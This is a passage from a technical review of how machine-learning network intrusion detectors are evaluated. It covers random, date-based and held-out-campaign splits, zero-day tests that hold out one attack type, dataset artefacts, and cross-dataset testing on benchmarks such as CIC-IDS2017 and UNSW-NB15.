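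On the corrected data, XGBoost's F1 fell from 0.949 with trees three levels deep to 0.863 with trees ten levels deep. One plausible reason is that deeper trees learn more details of particular campaigns that don't apply to later ones.

Models did worse when they also had to name the type of attack. The best F1 was 0.506 on the original CIC-IDS2017 and 0.288 on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, though it was 0.896 on the corrected data. Training a separate model for each attack type helped in some cases. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the detection rate for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) floods rose from 0.2% to 68.4%, but only about half of that model's alarms were correct.

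### Why the corrected data gave better results

The score of 0.949 counts against the view that detectors learn only artefacts. Both versions of CIC-IDS2017 come from the same recordings, and Campos held out campaigns in both. Models trained on the cleaner data detected most of the attack flows in campaigns they had not seen. If near-copies in training were the only reason for high scores, correcting the records should not have helped much once those copies were gone. This suggests that the faulty records had obscured patterns that carry over from one campaign to another.

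Port scans probably explain part of the improvement. Campos merged them into one class with infiltration, in which an attacker works from a compromised machine inside the network. In the original data, this class has 158,840 flows from two campaigns, and nearly all the flows come from Friday's port scans. The corrected version has 230,869 flows from three campaigns. Most of the additional flows are probably the Thursday port scans that the original dataset labels as benign.

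If Friday is held out, a model trained on the original labels would see tens of thousands of scans marked as benign and then have to flag similar scans as attacks. With the corrected labels, it could learn from Thursday's scans what Friday's look like. In the original data, the model that had to name attack types identified no flows in the merged class. If the best binary model also missed all of these flows, they would make up more than half of its missed attack flows.

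In the corrected data, the merged class makes up 46% of all attack flows, so good performance on port scans greatly raises the overall score. A model that recognises Friday's scans after training on Thursday's has generalised from one campaign to another, but this is weak evidence that it can detect other attacks.

Campos also kept only successful attacks from the corrected dataset. Failed attempts can look much like ordinary failed connections, so removing them may have made the task easier. He did not run a random split on the corrected data, so his results do not show how much leakage would have raised the score.

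The comparison suggests only that artefacts and leakage do not fully explain high scores, and that bad labels can lower a detector's score as well as raise it. A model can still score 0.949 by relying on an artefact that all the campaigns share.

### Detecting cross-site scripting without the page content

In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a website to deliver malicious code to other visitors' browsers. Analysts usually recognise it from suspicious text in web requests, but flow records do not contain that text. Campos was therefore surprised that his models detected a relatively high share of these attacks in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, even in campaigns held out from training.

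He suspects that the models recognised how the researchers staged the attack, perhaps from packet timing, flow length or the number of bytes sent. The dataset has only 230 such flows, from two campaigns. If the researchers used the same scripts both times, learning the traits of one campaign would help a model detect the other. A real attacker using different tools might produce traffic with none of those traits.

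Campos did not test this explanation. An automated attack might also send requests at unusual intervals on any network, and a detector could reasonably flag that pattern. But the model would then have learned to recognise automation, and it might flag a harmless script that checks whether a website is working.

### Splitting by date

When researchers split data by date, they train a detector on older records and test it on newer ones, imitating the order in which it would encounter attacks. Much of the early work on date-based splits concerned malware, which changes as its developers add functions and try to avoid detection. A random split lets a detector train on malware that appeared later than the malware it is tested on.

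Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) set out three constraints for such tests in *TESSERACT*, a study of Android malware detectors:

1. Every app in the training set must be older than every app in the test set.
2. In each test period, the harmless and malicious apps must come from the same dates. Otherwise, a detector can use signs of an app's age as a shortcut.
3. The share of malware in the test set must match the share a detector would encounter in use, because precision and F1 depend on it.

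They also proposed a measure of how well performance holds up, called area under time. If f(1), f(2), …, f(N) are a detector's F1 scores in N successive test periods, then

area under time = [1/(N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2,

where the sum runs from k = 1 to N − 1. A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 in four successive periods has an area under time of 0.62. One that scores 0.9 throughout has an area of 0.9. A test that looked only at the first period could not distinguish between them.

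Arp and colleagues call the underlying mistake temporal snooping and cite several studies that found it in malware detection. In their own experiment with Google Play and Chinese app stores, they deliberately ignored dates, and they acknowledge that this made the scores too high.

*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026) applies date splits to CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which covers ten days of traffic. A random forest, LightGBM and a neural network each sort flows into one benign class and 14 attack classes. The study keeps the models' settings the same and compares three ways of splitting the flows 60/40 between training and test sets.

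| Split | Macro-F1 over 15 classes |
|---|---|
| Random | About 0.8 |
| Earliest 60% of each class for training, latest 40% for testing | About 0.8 |
| Earliest 60% of the whole dataset for training, latest 40% for testing | About 0.02 |

The sharp drop in the last row comes mainly from attacks that were missing from training. Researchers had run different attacks on different days, so seven types occurred only after the cut-off. The random forest scored zero on all seven because a classifier cannot predict a class that was absent from its training data. It would have scored zero even if it had labelled all these flows as other kinds of attack, so 0.02 is not an estimate of how many attacks would go unnoticed. The study does report, however, that the main failure was missed attacks, and that only 0.1% of benign flows raised an alarm.

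The second row is harder to interpret because many of the attacks ran only once. The earliest 60% and latest 40% of their flows therefore come from the same run, and a model can benefit from near-copies of test flows in the training data. This may be why the score barely differs from that of the random split. The study concludes instead that traffic within each class changes little over time.

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* trained models on the earliest 70% of each type of traffic in a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 and tested them on the latest 30%. A random forest's detection rate for known attacks fell only from 100% to 99.5%, and a neural network's from 99.9% to 96.2%. Both models' false-positive rates rose from 1.0% to 1.6%. On a busy network, that 60% increase in false alarms could matter more than the lower detection rates.

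These studies also cover too little time to measure decay as *TESSERACT* does. Malware collections can span years, while CIC-IDS2017 covers five days. A date split on such a dataset mostly tests whether a detector can handle the next attack on the schedule. Software can also misread the dates. The timestamps in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 put the day before the month, and *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* found that software expecting the month first reduces the ten days to two.

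### How published studies test their detectors

Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on machine learning published at leading security conferences in the previous decade. Two reviewers read each paper independently, and a third helped resolve disagreements. The table shows how many papers fully exhibited each of ten pitfalls.

| Pitfall | Meaning | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem well | 18 |
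| Data snooping | Training uses information unavailable in practice | 17 |
| Lab-only evaluation | The paper does not discuss practical limitations | 14 |
| Inappropriate measures | The scores ignore needs such as few false alarms | 10 |
| Spurious correlations | The model can rely on artefacts | 6 |
| Inappropriate baseline | The comparison omits simpler or established methods | 6 |
| Inappropriate threat model | The paper ignores attacks on the model itself | 5 |
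| Inaccurate labels | Wrong or unstable labels affect the results | 3 |
| Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune settings on the test data | 3 |
| Base-rate fallacy | The interpretation ignores how rare attacks are | 3 |

Including partial cases, sampling bias affected 27 papers and data snooping affected 22. Every paper had at least three pitfalls. The low count for spurious correlations may be an underestimate, because reviewers often couldn't tell whether they were present when a paper didn't try to explain its model's decisions.

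These figures do not give the share of intrusion detectors tested on random splits, because only four of the 30 papers were about network intrusion detection. Besides temporal snooping, data snooping also includes using the test set to choose features, or removing outliers based on statistics from the whole dataset. The review does show that papers with such problems appear at the field's best conferences. When Arp and colleagues surveyed the papers' authors, 44% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that data snooping was easy to avoid.

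In the 2023 paper *SoK: Pragmatic Assessment of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge"), Apruzzese, Laskov and Schneider argue that published research makes it hard to estimate how useful intrusion detectors would be to the people who would run them. Many papers aim mainly to outperform earlier work and neglect practical factors such as hardware. The team reassessed existing methods with hundreds of configurations on four hardware platforms and surveyed security practitioners.

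Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2023), in *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets*, describe a typical paper in the field as one that proposes a detector, trains and tests it on one or more public datasets, and reports nearly perfect results. They argue that most such results hold only for the dataset that produced them. Splitting the data by random sampling destroys the order of the traffic, which is a particular problem for neural networks with memory, and may leave rare attacks out of one part of the split.

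An overall score can hide a failure to detect rare attacks. Suppose a test has 9,900 flows from a common attack and 50 from each of two rare ones. A detector that catches only the common attack has a detection rate of 99%. Another that misses 100 flows of the common attack but catches all the rare ones has the same rate. The second is much more useful, but the two would look equal in a paper that reported only the overall rate.

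Recent papers describe similar habits. Campos discusses a dozen studies that report high scores on his datasets. Many of these studies split the data randomly. Chizari et al. (2026) found in *A Tri-Axis Systematic Literature Review of AI-Powered Cyber Defense* that researchers still rely heavily on a few public benchmarks, including CIC-IDS2017 and UNSW-NB15. El Mahdaouy et al. list random splitting among the flaws that inflate scores, and report that performance falls substantially in stricter tests.

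Dataset makers could help by providing an official split. Goldschmidt and Chudá point out that many datasets have none, so each team chooses its own and their results can't be compared. Some researchers use random splits even though they know the risk. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) warns that its cross-validation puts flows from one campaign in both training and test sets. It adds a date split on CIC-IDS2017 to estimate the effect.

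### Artefacts that survive a stricter split

Holding out campaigns removes near-copies from training, but it does not change the attacker's machine, the tools or the network. In the invented lab dataset, every attack packet has a time-to-live value of 62. If the researchers had recorded ten campaigns from that machine and held out one at a time, the time-to-live rule would have scored 100% every time. The timestamp shortcut in Roy and Minu's experiments also still worked when they split the data by capture file, because captures of the same attack came from the same period.

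UNSW-NB15 may be another example. With campaigns held out, Campos's random forest separated attacks from benign traffic with a balanced accuracy (the average share of each class classified correctly) of 99.3%. When the model also had to name the attack, its balanced accuracy fell to 38.2%, and it labelled many denial-of-service and shellcode flows as exploits. Campos attributes the confusion mainly to the small number of examples in some classes. But Flood's team had found that several classes contain what appear to be the same flows under different labels, which would also make those classes hard to tell apart.

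The model could have scored 99.3% without learning what attacks look like in general. Campos divided the dataset into four campaigns, but its makers had run their traffic generator only twice, so at least two of the four came from the same run. Each campaign also contained all nine attack types from the same commercial generator. Time-to-live values in this dataset reveal the sender's operating system, and Campos mentions removing a feature derived from them but doesn't mention removing the values themselves. The model could have relied on those values and still passed his test.

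## Tests that hold out a whole type of attack

Campaign hold-out mostly tests detectors on new runs of attack types they have trained on. A zero-day attack may look like nothing in the training data. To imitate this, researchers remove every record of one attack type before training, then measure how much of that type the detector catches. A careful version of this held-out attack test has six steps:

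1. Choose an attack type and remove all its records from the training data.
2. Train the detector on benign traffic and the remaining attack types.
3. Score a separate set of benign flows, the validation set, and choose a threshold that only a fixed share of them exceeds, such as 1%.
4. Apply the detector to the removed type. Its detection rate is the share of these records that score above the threshold.
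5. Measure the false-positive rate on a third set of benign flows, to check that it is still close to 1%.
6. Put the removed type back and repeat the process with the next one.

With 20,000 benign validation flows, for example, the threshold for a 1% false-positive rate lies just below the 200th-highest score. Researchers must not adjust this threshold after seeing the removed type's scores, because a defender could not do that with an unknown attack. Anomaly detectors train only on benign traffic, so every attack is already unseen and no type has to be removed, but they still need a threshold.

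### New names for familiar attacks

The oldest form of this test is built into KDD99 and NSL-KDD, whose test data include attack types missing from their training data. *Machine Learning Techniques for Intrusion Detection* (2013) describes an early comparison in which supervised detectors generally did better than unsupervised ones on known attacks, but the supervised detectors' detection rate dropped significantly when the test included unseen attacks.

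Results on NSL-KDD vary widely. *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues, 2021) summarises two earlier studies. One reported an average accuracy of 88.3% on unseen attacks. The other tested its method on two attacks, apache2 and saint, and reached 34.7%, compared with 13.6% for a decision tree.

However, an attack with a new name may still behave like attacks in the training data. Apache2 is a denial-of-service attack and saint is a network probe, and the training data contain other attacks of both kinds. *Jev-IDS* (Severo, Quincozes and Dias, 2026) still uses this form of the test. It tests Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities, after giving it one labelled example of each broad traffic category in NSL-KDD. In a pilot with 300 flows, Jev detected 79.0% of all attacks and 83.8% of those whose names were missing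 from its examples, so the "novel" attacks were no harder to detect than the others.

### Training on benign traffic alone

Hindy, Atkinson and colleagues (2020), in *Utilising Deep Learning Techniques for Effective Zero-Day Attack Detection*, trained two anomaly detectors on benign traffic and treated each attack type as a zero-day attack. One was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a record into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. For CIC-IDS2017, it compressed 18 features into nine. The reconstruction error is

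error = (1/18) × Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²,

where xᵢ is the original value of a feature and x̂ᵢ is the reconstructed one. An autoencoder that has learned to reconstruct benign flows should make larger errors on unfamiliar ones, so the detector flags every flow whose error exceeds a threshold. The other detector, a one-class support vector machine, draws a boundary around most of the benign records and flags everything outside it.

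The table shows the autoencoder's results on CIC-IDS2017. The first row gives its false-positive rate, and the others give its detection rates.

| Traffic | Threshold 0.15 | Threshold 0.10 | Threshold 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign flows flagged | 4.8% | 9.5% | 18.9% |
| Hulk (denial of service) | 98.2% | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| DDoS | 92.2% | 97.9% | 99.7% |
| Port scan | 28.4% | 75.2% | 98.5% |
| SSH password guessing | 8.4% | 78.1% | 80.5% |
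| FTP password guessing | 5.3% | 6.7% | 82.8% |
| Botnet | 17.8% | 37.2% | 66.9% |
| Slowhttptest (denial of service) | 24.0% | 28.1% | 39.0% |

The paper's summary gives a zero-day detection accuracy of 75–98% for this dataset, but several attacks fall well below that range at every threshold. Many of the best results also require the lowest threshold, at which the detector would raise 189,000 false alarms per million benign flows. Only the heavy floods are detected well at all three thresholds, which fits the expectation that floods look unlike benign traffic, while password guessing may resemble it.

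Hindy and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder detects complex attacks better than the support vector machine. This comparison is unreliable on CIC-IDS2017 because the published table for the support vector machine seems to have its rows shifted. The values for FTP password guessing are exactly 100% minus those for benign traffic.

The NSL-KDD results allow a fairer comparison because they include settings where each detector flags about 15% of the benign records in the test file. At those settings, both detect 94.7% of denial-of-service attacks, all the probes and 83.8% of privilege escalations. The autoencoder does better only on break-ins from outside, detecting 96.0% against the other detector's 90.3%. On the training file, the two are nearly equal on all four attack families when their false-positive rates are similar.

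### Removing one attack type at a time

Sarhan and colleagues applied the test to supervised detectors. They trained a random forest and a neural network on eight of the nine attack types in UNSW-NB15, then measured the share of the ninth type that each model flagged, which they call the zero-day detection rate. They repeated this for every type and with two sets of features describing the same recorded packets, the original set and a set of 43 that members of the same team had proposed as a standard. They removed addresses, ports and timestamps.

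| Removed type | Neural network, original features | Random forest, original | Neural network, standard features | Random forest, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzers | 20.1% | 14.8% | 76.2% | 51.3% |
| Exploits | 90.3% | 94.4% | 81.5% | 59.3% |
| Generic (attacks on ciphers) | 95.9% | 59.1% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Analysis | 84.4% | 81.4% | 88.5% | 88.0% |
| Reconnaissance | 91.8% | 89.1% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
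| Denial of service | 92.8% | 96.9% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| Shellcode | 97.2% | 90.8% | 98.6% | 95.9% |
| Backdoors | 99.0% | 99.6% | 97.3% | 99.5% |
| Worms | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These results are far better than the autoencoder's, with false-positive rates of at most 0.6%. The main failure was on fuzzers, tools that send a program large amounts of malformed input to find weaknesses. With the original features, both models' detection rates for fuzzers were about 70 percentage points lower when fuzzers were left out of the training data.

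The choice of features changed some results substantially, even though the attacks were the same. The standard features more than tripled the detection rate for fuzzers, but the random forest's rate for exploits fell from 94.4% to 59.3%. A held-out detection rate therefore depends on the attack, the features and the model together, and it would be misleading to call fuzzers undetectable or exploits easy to detect based on one column of results.

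Sarhan and colleagues suggest that models fail on attacks whose features have an unusual distribution. They measured how unusual each attack type was with the Wasserstein distance, which Layeghy and colleagues had used to compare staged with real traffic. They calculated the distance between the training data without that type and the test data with it, then averaged it over all features. With the original features, the distance was about 0.2 for most types, about 0.5 for fuzzers and exploits, and about 1.0 for generic attacks.

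The explanation fits only some of the results. Generic attacks were the most distant, but the neural network detected 95.9% of them. Exploits were as distant as fuzzers, but both models detected at least 90% of them. The explanation fits the results with the standard features better, since fuzzers and exploits had the largest distances and the lowest detection rates.

There is also a problem with the measurement. Let F be the distribution of one feature in the training data, G its distribution in the removed type, and p that type's share of the test data. If the two datasets are otherwise alike, the test data have the distribution (1 − p)F + pG, and the distance is

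W(F, (1 − p)F + pG) = p × W(F, G).

The distance therefore depends on both how many records a type has and how different they are. *A Comprehensive Study of Supervised Machine Learning Models for Zero-Day Attack Detection* (Lotfi and Lotfi, 2025) lists 215,481 generic records, 44,525 exploits and 24,246 fuzzers in UNSW-NB15. These three types have the most records and the largest distances. The dataset has only 174 worm records, so worms would have a small distance however unusual they were.

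The high detection rates are also open to doubt. Flood's team found that attack classes in UNSW-NB15 overlap, so removing one type can leave near-copies of it in the training data. Sarhan and colleagues list the identifying fields they removed, but the dataset's revealing time-to-live values are not among them.

Aisida (2024), in *Zero-Day Attack Detection Framework for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, repeated the test on the same dataset with different feature selection and data preparation. His random forest detected 100% of the attacks in seven of the nine types. In the earlier study, a random forest with the original features reached 100% only for worms. Perfect detection of seven held-out types would be surprising if each type had its own behaviour, and an artefact common to the whole dataset would explain it more easily.

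### Scores that hide the removed type

Some studies hold out attack types but don't report how many of the held-out records the detector caught. Lotfi and Lotfi held out the four rarest types in half of UNSW-NB15 and added them to a test set that also contained known attacks. They recommend XGBoost as fast and highly accurate at detecting zero-day attacks, but the 81.4% detection rate it reached after they balanced the training data covers known and held-out attacks together.

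The paper reports roughly 22,000 known attack records and 2,649 unseen ones in the test set. XGBoost missed about 4,500 attacks in total, so it could have missed every unseen attack or none of them. The random forest detected 94.4% of all attacks, which guarantees only that it caught at least about half of the unseen ones.

A score that includes benign traffic can hide even more. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* held out the botnet and infiltration attacks of CIC-IDS2017. No model detected any of the 159 attack flows, but the weighted F1, which weights each class's F1 by its size, stayed above 0.97 because 99.9% of the test flows were benign. The study also reports the detection rate separately, which makes the failure visible, though the sample is tiny and includes only two infiltration flows.

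### Supervised and unsupervised detectors compared

In *Which algorithm can detect unknown attacks?*, Zoppi, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023) ran a much broader comparison, with 47 detectors and 11 datasets. They kept the test half of each dataset unchanged and removed one attack category at a time from the training half, which produced 58 reduced training sets. They also trained every detector on the 11 complete training sets.

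Their unsupervised detectors learn from unlabelled records. FastABOD, for example, measures the angles that a record forms with pairs of its neighbours. A record in the middle of a cluster has neighbours in many directions, but an outlier's neighbours all lie in roughly the same direction, so the angles vary less.

The team also tested meta-learning, which here means combining several copies of a model. In bagging, each copy trains on a different random sample of the data and the copies vote. Boosting combines many weak models, each trained quickly on a small part of the data. Random forests use bagging and XGBoost uses boosting, but both techniques also work with unsupervised models.

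| Detector | Type | Accuracy | All attacks detected | Unseen attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Supervised, boosted | 94.8% | 82% | 38% |
| Random forest | Supervised, bagged | 94.5% | 74% | 35% |
| Decision tree | Supervised | 93.5% | 73% | 40% |
| AutoGluon | Supervised neural network | 90.1% | 70% | 36% |
| One-class support vector machine | Unsupervised | 87.1% | 59% | 54% |
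| FastABOD | Unsupervised | 85.3% | 65% | 64% |
| FastABOD, boosted | Unsupervised, boosted | 90.8% | 76% | 65% |

Supervised detectors made fewer mistakes overall but missed about three in five unseen attacks. Boosted FastABOD, an unsupervised method, caught almost two-thirds of the unseen attacks. Zoppi and colleagues conclude that unsupervised meta-learning is the best choice for unknown attacks. They also find that it tends to be more accurate overall than XGBoost once unknown attacks exceed about 10% of the test set. Unknown attacks would normally make up a far smaller share of the traffic on a working network.

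The comparison does not hold the false-positive rate constant. The researchers acknowledge that unsupervised detectors tend to raise more false alarms, and a detector can catch more unseen attacks by flagging more traffic. The researchers also chose each detector's settings by how well its output matched the labels, so even the unsupervised detectors benefited from labelled data. A defender with only unlabelled traffic could not choose settings this way.

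### Detection at a 1% false-positive rate

In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Abdulhamid Zaro tested two tree-based models and two neural networks on the corrected CIC-IDS2017 data, without addresses, ports or timestamps. One neural network was convolutional, which means it detects local patterns in its input. The other was a small transformer, which learns how much weight to give each feature based on the others. Zaro set the same false-alarm limit for every detector.

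Zaro set each threshold so that 1% of 20,000 benign validation flows would raise an alarm. He ran the experiment with five random seeds, which determine the sampled flows and the models' starting values. When the training data included all six attack types and the split was random, every model detected at least 99.9% of attack flows. The next table shows the average detection rate for each type when it was left out of training.

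| Removed type | Test flows per seed | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoS | 5,000 | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| DDoS | 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scan | 2,309 | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 2,080 | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 221 | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attacks | 32 | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
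| Mean of six types | | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

Models that performed almost identically on known attacks differed by more than 50 percentage points on unseen ones. Near-copies in the random split may have helped with the known attacks, but they cannot explain the whole gap between known and unseen attacks. When Zaro split the data by date, his three models still detected nearly all known attacks, but their average detection rates for unseen types were 69.6% for the random forest, 37.2% for XGBoost and 18.2% for the convolutional network.

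Detection rates also varied widely between seeds, which the averages don't show. The transformer detected 88.2% of unseen botnet flows with one seed and none with the other four. The random forest detected more than 80% of unseen port scans with two seeds but less than 26% with the other three. A study that trained each model only once could report a high or a low detection rate, and readers couldn't tell how much of it was due to chance. The figures for web attacks and botnets are especially uncertain because they come from few flows.

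Detectors trained only on benign traffic did worse on average than all four supervised models. An autoencoder detected 4.6% of the attacks, and an isolation forest, which looks for records that a few random cuts can separate from the rest, detected 10.5%. At a 1% false-positive rate, an attack has to look stranger than 99% of benign flows, and many benign flows are odd. This strict limit helps explain why Hindy and colleagues and Zoppi and colleagues found higher detection rates for such detectors. The 2020 autoencoder needed a false-positive rate of 19% for its best results.

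Zaro also tried a simple method designed for unfamiliar inputs. He trained the tree-based models to classify traffic by type, then flagged any flow they classified as an attack or classified as benign with low confidence. This raised XGBoost's average from 40.2% to 52.7% but lowered the random forest's from 76.2% to 67.0%.

The detectors looked much better when measured by AUROC. The benign-only detectors averaged about 0.9, and XGBoost scored 0.949 on unseen port scans while detecting only 10% of them. This could happen if, for example, 10% of the attack flows scored higher than every benign flow, and the other 90% scored higher than 94.3% of benign flows but lower than the rest. The AUROC would then be 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.943 = 0.949, but at a 1% false-positive rate the detector would catch only the first 10%. To catch the rest, it would have to flag almost 6% of benign traffic.

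Zaro repeated the test on corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018 data with three models and three seeds. The random forest averaged 83.3%, XGBoost 71.0% and the convolutional network 28.5%. XGBoost detected every password-guessing flow when that type was missing from training, compared with 4.2% on the 2017 data. Port scans remained difficult for all three models, with detection rates of 11–45%.

### Why altered attacks are a poor substitute

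Unknown attacks are hard to obtain, so some researchers create artificial ones from known attacks. They may change the features of existing records, blend records of different types or train a model to generate new ones. Zaro originally planned to use altered and blended attacks as his zero-day test. He added the held-out types only to check that the artificial attacks behaved like new ones, but they did not.

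He altered records of known attacks to find changes that would make the detector miss the attacks. He changed only features that an attacker could influence, such as the size and timing of packets, and left others, such as the server's responses, as they were. In the main comparison, the changes could at most roughly double the value of a typical feature. For each model, he took the lowest detection rate that any of the search methods produced.

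| Model | Altered known attacks | Held-out attack types | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% | 24 |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% | 60 |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% | 65 |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% | 72 |

An altered record starts from an attack that the detector was trained on. If a password-guessing connection normally has 20 packets and an attacker raises that to 25, the record still looks much like the training examples. A port scan may have only one or two packets and a completely different pattern of replies. A model can therefore keep detecting slightly altered password-guessing flows without having learned anything about scans.

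Testing on blends of known attacks doesn't solve this problem, because every blend lies between two attacks in the training data and a new attack may not. Zaro made such blends by averaging the features of two known attacks in varying proportions, and the models detected 71–95% of them.

Tests on altered attacks also do not reliably show which detector would be best against new ones. The random forest and XGBoost were equally robust to altered attacks, but the random forest detected almost twice as many attacks of unseen types. The transformer was more robust than the convolutional network but did slightly worse on unseen types. Across the four models, robustness and detection of unseen types had a rank correlation of 0.60, which is not statistically significant with so few models.

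Unrealistic records might have caused part of the gap, because most of the altered flows were internally inconsistent. For example, the byte rate did not equal the number of bytes divided by the duration. Zaro corrected these inconsistencies and repeated most of the searches, but the gap remained between 24 and 70 points. Averaging over attack types instead of flows also left a gap of 23 to 66 points. Robustness to altered attacks is still worth measuring, because attackers disguise known attacks, but it does not show whether a model can detect a new type of attack.

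### The choice of attack types

Every model in Zaro's main experiment detected all the unseen DDoS flows. A DDoS attack is a denial-of-service attack from many machines, and the training data still contained ordinary denial-of-service attacks. If he had put both in one category and removed them together, the models would have had no example of a flood to learn from, and their results on the same DDoS flows might have been very different.

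Detection does not transfer equally well in both directions between similar attack types. The two neural networks detected all the DDoS flows after training on DoS, but only about 4% of DoS flows after training on DDoS. One likely reason is that the DoS category covers several tools, including slow attacks that hold connections open, so it gives a model more varied examples.

Researchers can make the test easier or harder by changing how they define attack types. Holding out one password-guessing tool is easier than holding out all password guessing, because the model still trains on the other tools. Both choices are reasonable, since real zero-day attacks also vary in how much they resemble older ones. But results from studies with different categories are not comparable, and an average over types depends on which types the dataset's makers included.

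XGBoost's average in Zaro's main experiment also depends on which attack types are included and how they are weighted. It is 40.2% if all six types count equally, 53.0% for the four largest types, and 70.0% if each type is weighted by its number of test flows. The last figure is high mainly because most of those flows are DoS or DDoS.

### Shortcuts shared by all the attacks

An attack type held out of training still comes from the same network as the training data and, in many datasets, from the same attacker's machine. If the invented lab had also recorded port scans from its one Linux machine, the time-to-live rule learned from password guessing would catch every scan, giving a zero-day detection rate of 100%.

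In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) found a dataset artefact in a public benchmark of attacks on websites. The benchmark's test program puts the malicious text of every attack into the same simple request. A classifier that saw only the form of each request, without its values, separated attacks from benign requests with an AUROC of 1.000. All seven attack types share this form, so the classifier would do equally well on a type left out of its training data.

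The researchers removed the shortcut by inserting each malicious text into a request recorded during ordinary browsing. The same classifier's AUROC fell to 0.496, no better than guessing. They then held out one attack type at a time and set thresholds that flagged 5% of benign requests. The hardest type for the supervised detectors was path traversal, an attempt to reach files outside a website's public folders.

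| Detector | Path traversal in training | Path traversal held out |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, a language model | 99.8% | 55.4% |
| Laya, a model similar to Jev, trained on the known attacks | 99.3% | 31.1% |
| Model based on short runs of characters | 97.3% | 2.1% |

Both columns use the same attack requests, so the drop comes from removing path traversal from training. ModernBERT came within two percentage points of the best detector on four of the seven types, so path traversal was not typical. Its results also ranged from 50% to 81% over ten training runs. The run that reached 81% detected only 6% when Kisielewicz and colleagues lowered the false-positive rate to 0.1%.

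They also tested Jev and a similar model called Clef, without training either on the attacks. Both detected at least 97.6% of every type at the 5% rate. But the companies behind them have not fully disclosed their training data, which may include these public attacks. If a model has already trained on an attack type, holding that type out does not make it new to the model. The same uncertainty affects Jev's results on NSL-KDD, a dataset that has been public for many years.

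No comparable check exists for Zaro's results. He removed addresses, ports and timestamps but kept the initial window size, which depends partly on the sender's operating system. Most of the attacks in CIC-IDS2017 came from a single Kali Linux machine, so the random forest may have detected some unseen attacks by recognising that machine. This would also fit its robustness to altered attacks, since the alterations left the window size unchanged. The low scores are harder to dismiss, because even if the attacks shared an artefact, it did not help the neural networks detect unseen port scans or password guessing.

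Researchers can test for such shortcuts by removing only the harmful part of an attack. Kisielewicz and colleagues took 62 requests that exploited recent vulnerabilities and replaced the malicious value in each with an ordinary one, such as a search term or a file name. Jev still flagged 37% of these harmless requests, and detectors trained on older exploits flagged at least half. To test detectors that use flow records, researchers could browse the web normally and log in successfully from the attacker's machine. If a detector flagged this traffic as often as the attacks, it would have learned to recognise the machine.

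## Training on one dataset and testing on another

When researchers hold out a campaign or an attack type, the test data still come from the laboratory that produced the training data. In a cross-dataset test, they train the detector on one dataset (the source) and test it on another from a different network (the target). In the invented lab example, the time-to-live rule failed on a different network, while the failed-login rule kept working.

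Published results range from nearly perfect to worse than guessing, sometimes for the same pair of datasets. Choices about features, labels, scaling and thresholds can change the score greatly, so some of this variation has little to do with what the detectors learned.

### Setting up a fair test

Both datasets need the same features, and a feature's values have to mean the same thing in each. In *Cross-datasets evaluation of machine learning models for intrusion detection systems*, Al-Riyami, Lisitsa and Coenen revisited their 2018 work and found how much this matters. They had trained models on NSL-KDD and tested them on gureKDD, a dataset built to the KDD99 specifications, then swapped the two. F1 was about 0.99 when models were trained and tested on the same dataset, but the best score across datasets was 0.36 and most were below 0.10, which made it look as if the models had learned almost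 nothing about attacks.

The main cause was that the two datasets label each connection's network service differently. NSL-KDD has 70 service names and gureKDD has 24. For example, gureKDD labels all web traffic "http", while NSL-KDD divides it into four services by port number. After the team relabelled gureKDD to match NSL-KDD, a random forest trained on NSL-KDD reached an F1 of 0.996 on gureKDD, and one trained on gureKDD reached 0.914 on NSL-KDD.

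The F1 scores on gureKDD before and after the correction are not directly comparable. Judging from the published accuracy and F1 scores, attacks made up less than 4% of the test data before the correction and about 59% afterwards, and that change alone could raise F1. When the training and test datasets were swapped, the share of attacks in the test data stayed just under half, and the random forest's F1 still rose from 0.04 to over 0.91.

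Datasets recorded with different tools may have few features in common. In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) trained small models on Edge-IIoTset and tested them on Gotham, which has traffic from 104 smart devices, and WUSTL-IIoT-2021, which comes from an industrial control testbed. The datasets had at most the protocol, broad port categories and four TCP flags in common. WUSTL-IIoT-2021 lacks the flags, so the researchers filled those columns with zeros.

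Using fewer features can lower a model's score even when it is tested on the same network it was trained on. Hakim and colleagues allowed for this by using the same 16 features for tests within the source dataset. Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection*, used all the available features for tests within UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT, but only the seven shared features for tests between them. The loss they measured therefore combines the effects of changing the dataset and removing features.

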